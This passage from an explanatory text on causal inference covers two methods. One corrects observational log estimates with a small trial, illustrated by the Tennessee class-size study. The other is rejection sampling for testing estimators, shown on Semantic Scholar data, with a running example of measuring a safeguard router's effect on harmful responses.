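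Suppose an experiment covers risk scores of 0.5 and 0.6. At those scores, the log estimates of the effect are −2 and −4 points and the experimental estimates are −4 and −7, so the corrections to the log estimates are −2 and −3. Extending a straight line through these corrections gives −6 at a score of 0.9. If the log estimate there is −10, the corrected estimate is −16 points.

The extrapolation is fragile. The correction at 0.9 is four times the correction at 0.6 minus three times the correction at 0.5. If each of these has a standard error of 1 point, the result has a standard error of 5. The bias may also not follow a straight line. If it levelled off at −3 above a score of 0.6, the true effect at 0.9 would be −13, and we couldn't detect the mistake from either dataset. Sensitivity analysis can at least show how much the estimate changes if the bias follows other shapes. The method also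 needs overlap in the log, so it doesn't work with a fixed rule.

Kallus and colleagues tested the two-step method on 4,218 pupils from a randomized study of class sizes in Tennessee. Their small experiment used between 10% and 50% of the rural and inner-city pupils. They made a confounded log from all the other pupils, including the urban and suburban ones, by removing the higher-scoring half of those in small classes, then hid the type of area. The method consistently predicted the effects of small classes more accurately than models that used only the experiment or only the log.

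### Testing an estimator against a trial

Once a provider has a trial, it can also use it to test methods for analysing logs. Keith, Feldman and colleagues (2023), in *RCT Rejection Sampling for Causal Estimation Evaluation*, turn a trial into an artificial log with a known answer. The analyst picks a recorded feature C to act as the confounder and chooses how strongly treatment should depend on it. The procedure then keeps each case with probability

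P*(T | C) / (P(T) × M)

where P(T) is the chance of the case's treatment in the trial, P* is the chance that the analyst wants in the artificial log, and M is a constant that keeps the result at or below 1.

M is 1.9 when the procedure imitates the running example's router from a trial with equal arms. The procedure keeps 84% of treated and 21% of untreated high-risk requests, and 5% of treated and 100% of untreated low-risk requests. Among the requests it keeps, treatment depends on risk as it does in the router's log. It keeps about 53% of each risk group, so the mix of requests is unchanged and the trial's average effect is still the right answer. An earlier sampling method did not guarantee that the trial's average effect would remain the right answer. In a simulation with a true effect of 2.5 and 30% of cases treated, that method left a bias of 0.222 even after correct adjustment, compared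 with 0.009 for rejection sampling.

They applied the procedure to a trial with 69,675 observations on Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers. The site had randomly swapped the order of two buttons, and the outcome was whether a visitor clicked on one of them. The test used 4,379 observations of physics and medicine papers, with the field as the confounder. The estimators could adjust only for the words in each title and abstract. The table shows the average error as a share of the trial's effect. With no adjustment it was 21%, and adjusting for the field itself reduced it to 12%.

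| Estimator | With logistic regression | With boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome regression | 146% | 24% |
| Inverse weighting | 47% | 14% |
| Double machine learning with one constant effect | 191% | 13% |

With logistic regression, all of these adjustments did worse than no adjustment. The augmented estimator with boosted trees did best, about as well as adjusting for the field. Yet the two kinds of model had almost the same accuracy on held-out papers, so comparing their accuracy, though usually sensible, would not have shown which gave better estimates. One likely reason is that the accuracy measure depended only on how well the models ranked the cases. The logistic regressions gave extra weight to the rarer class, which inflates the predicted probability of a rare event without changing the ranking much. Analysts of safeguard logs may want to use the same weighting because harm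 is rare, so they should check that predicted and actual harm rates agree.

Keith and colleagues also suspect that the outcome models had too few examples. Only 7% of visits led to a click, and the smallest group, clicks on papers in the less common field, contained 34 documents. A safeguard trial would be more prone to this problem. With 315 requests per arm, about 330 would remain after rejection sampling, and roughly 30 of those would have harmful responses. A trial of this size is large enough to show that the router works, but it has too few examples to show which estimator to trust.

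The artificial log is also an easier test than a real one, because the words identified the field almost perfectly and the procedure requires overlap. A method that passes may still fail on a real log where hidden intent affects the results or a fixed rule decides which requests get the safeguard. The provider can include the real hidden confounders by comparing the trial's result with an estimate from its actual log for the same kinds of request. The trial's precision limits this check. If the trial has just enough power to detect an effect of 6.6 points, the comparison can reliably detect a bias in the log estimate only if the bias is at least about that large.
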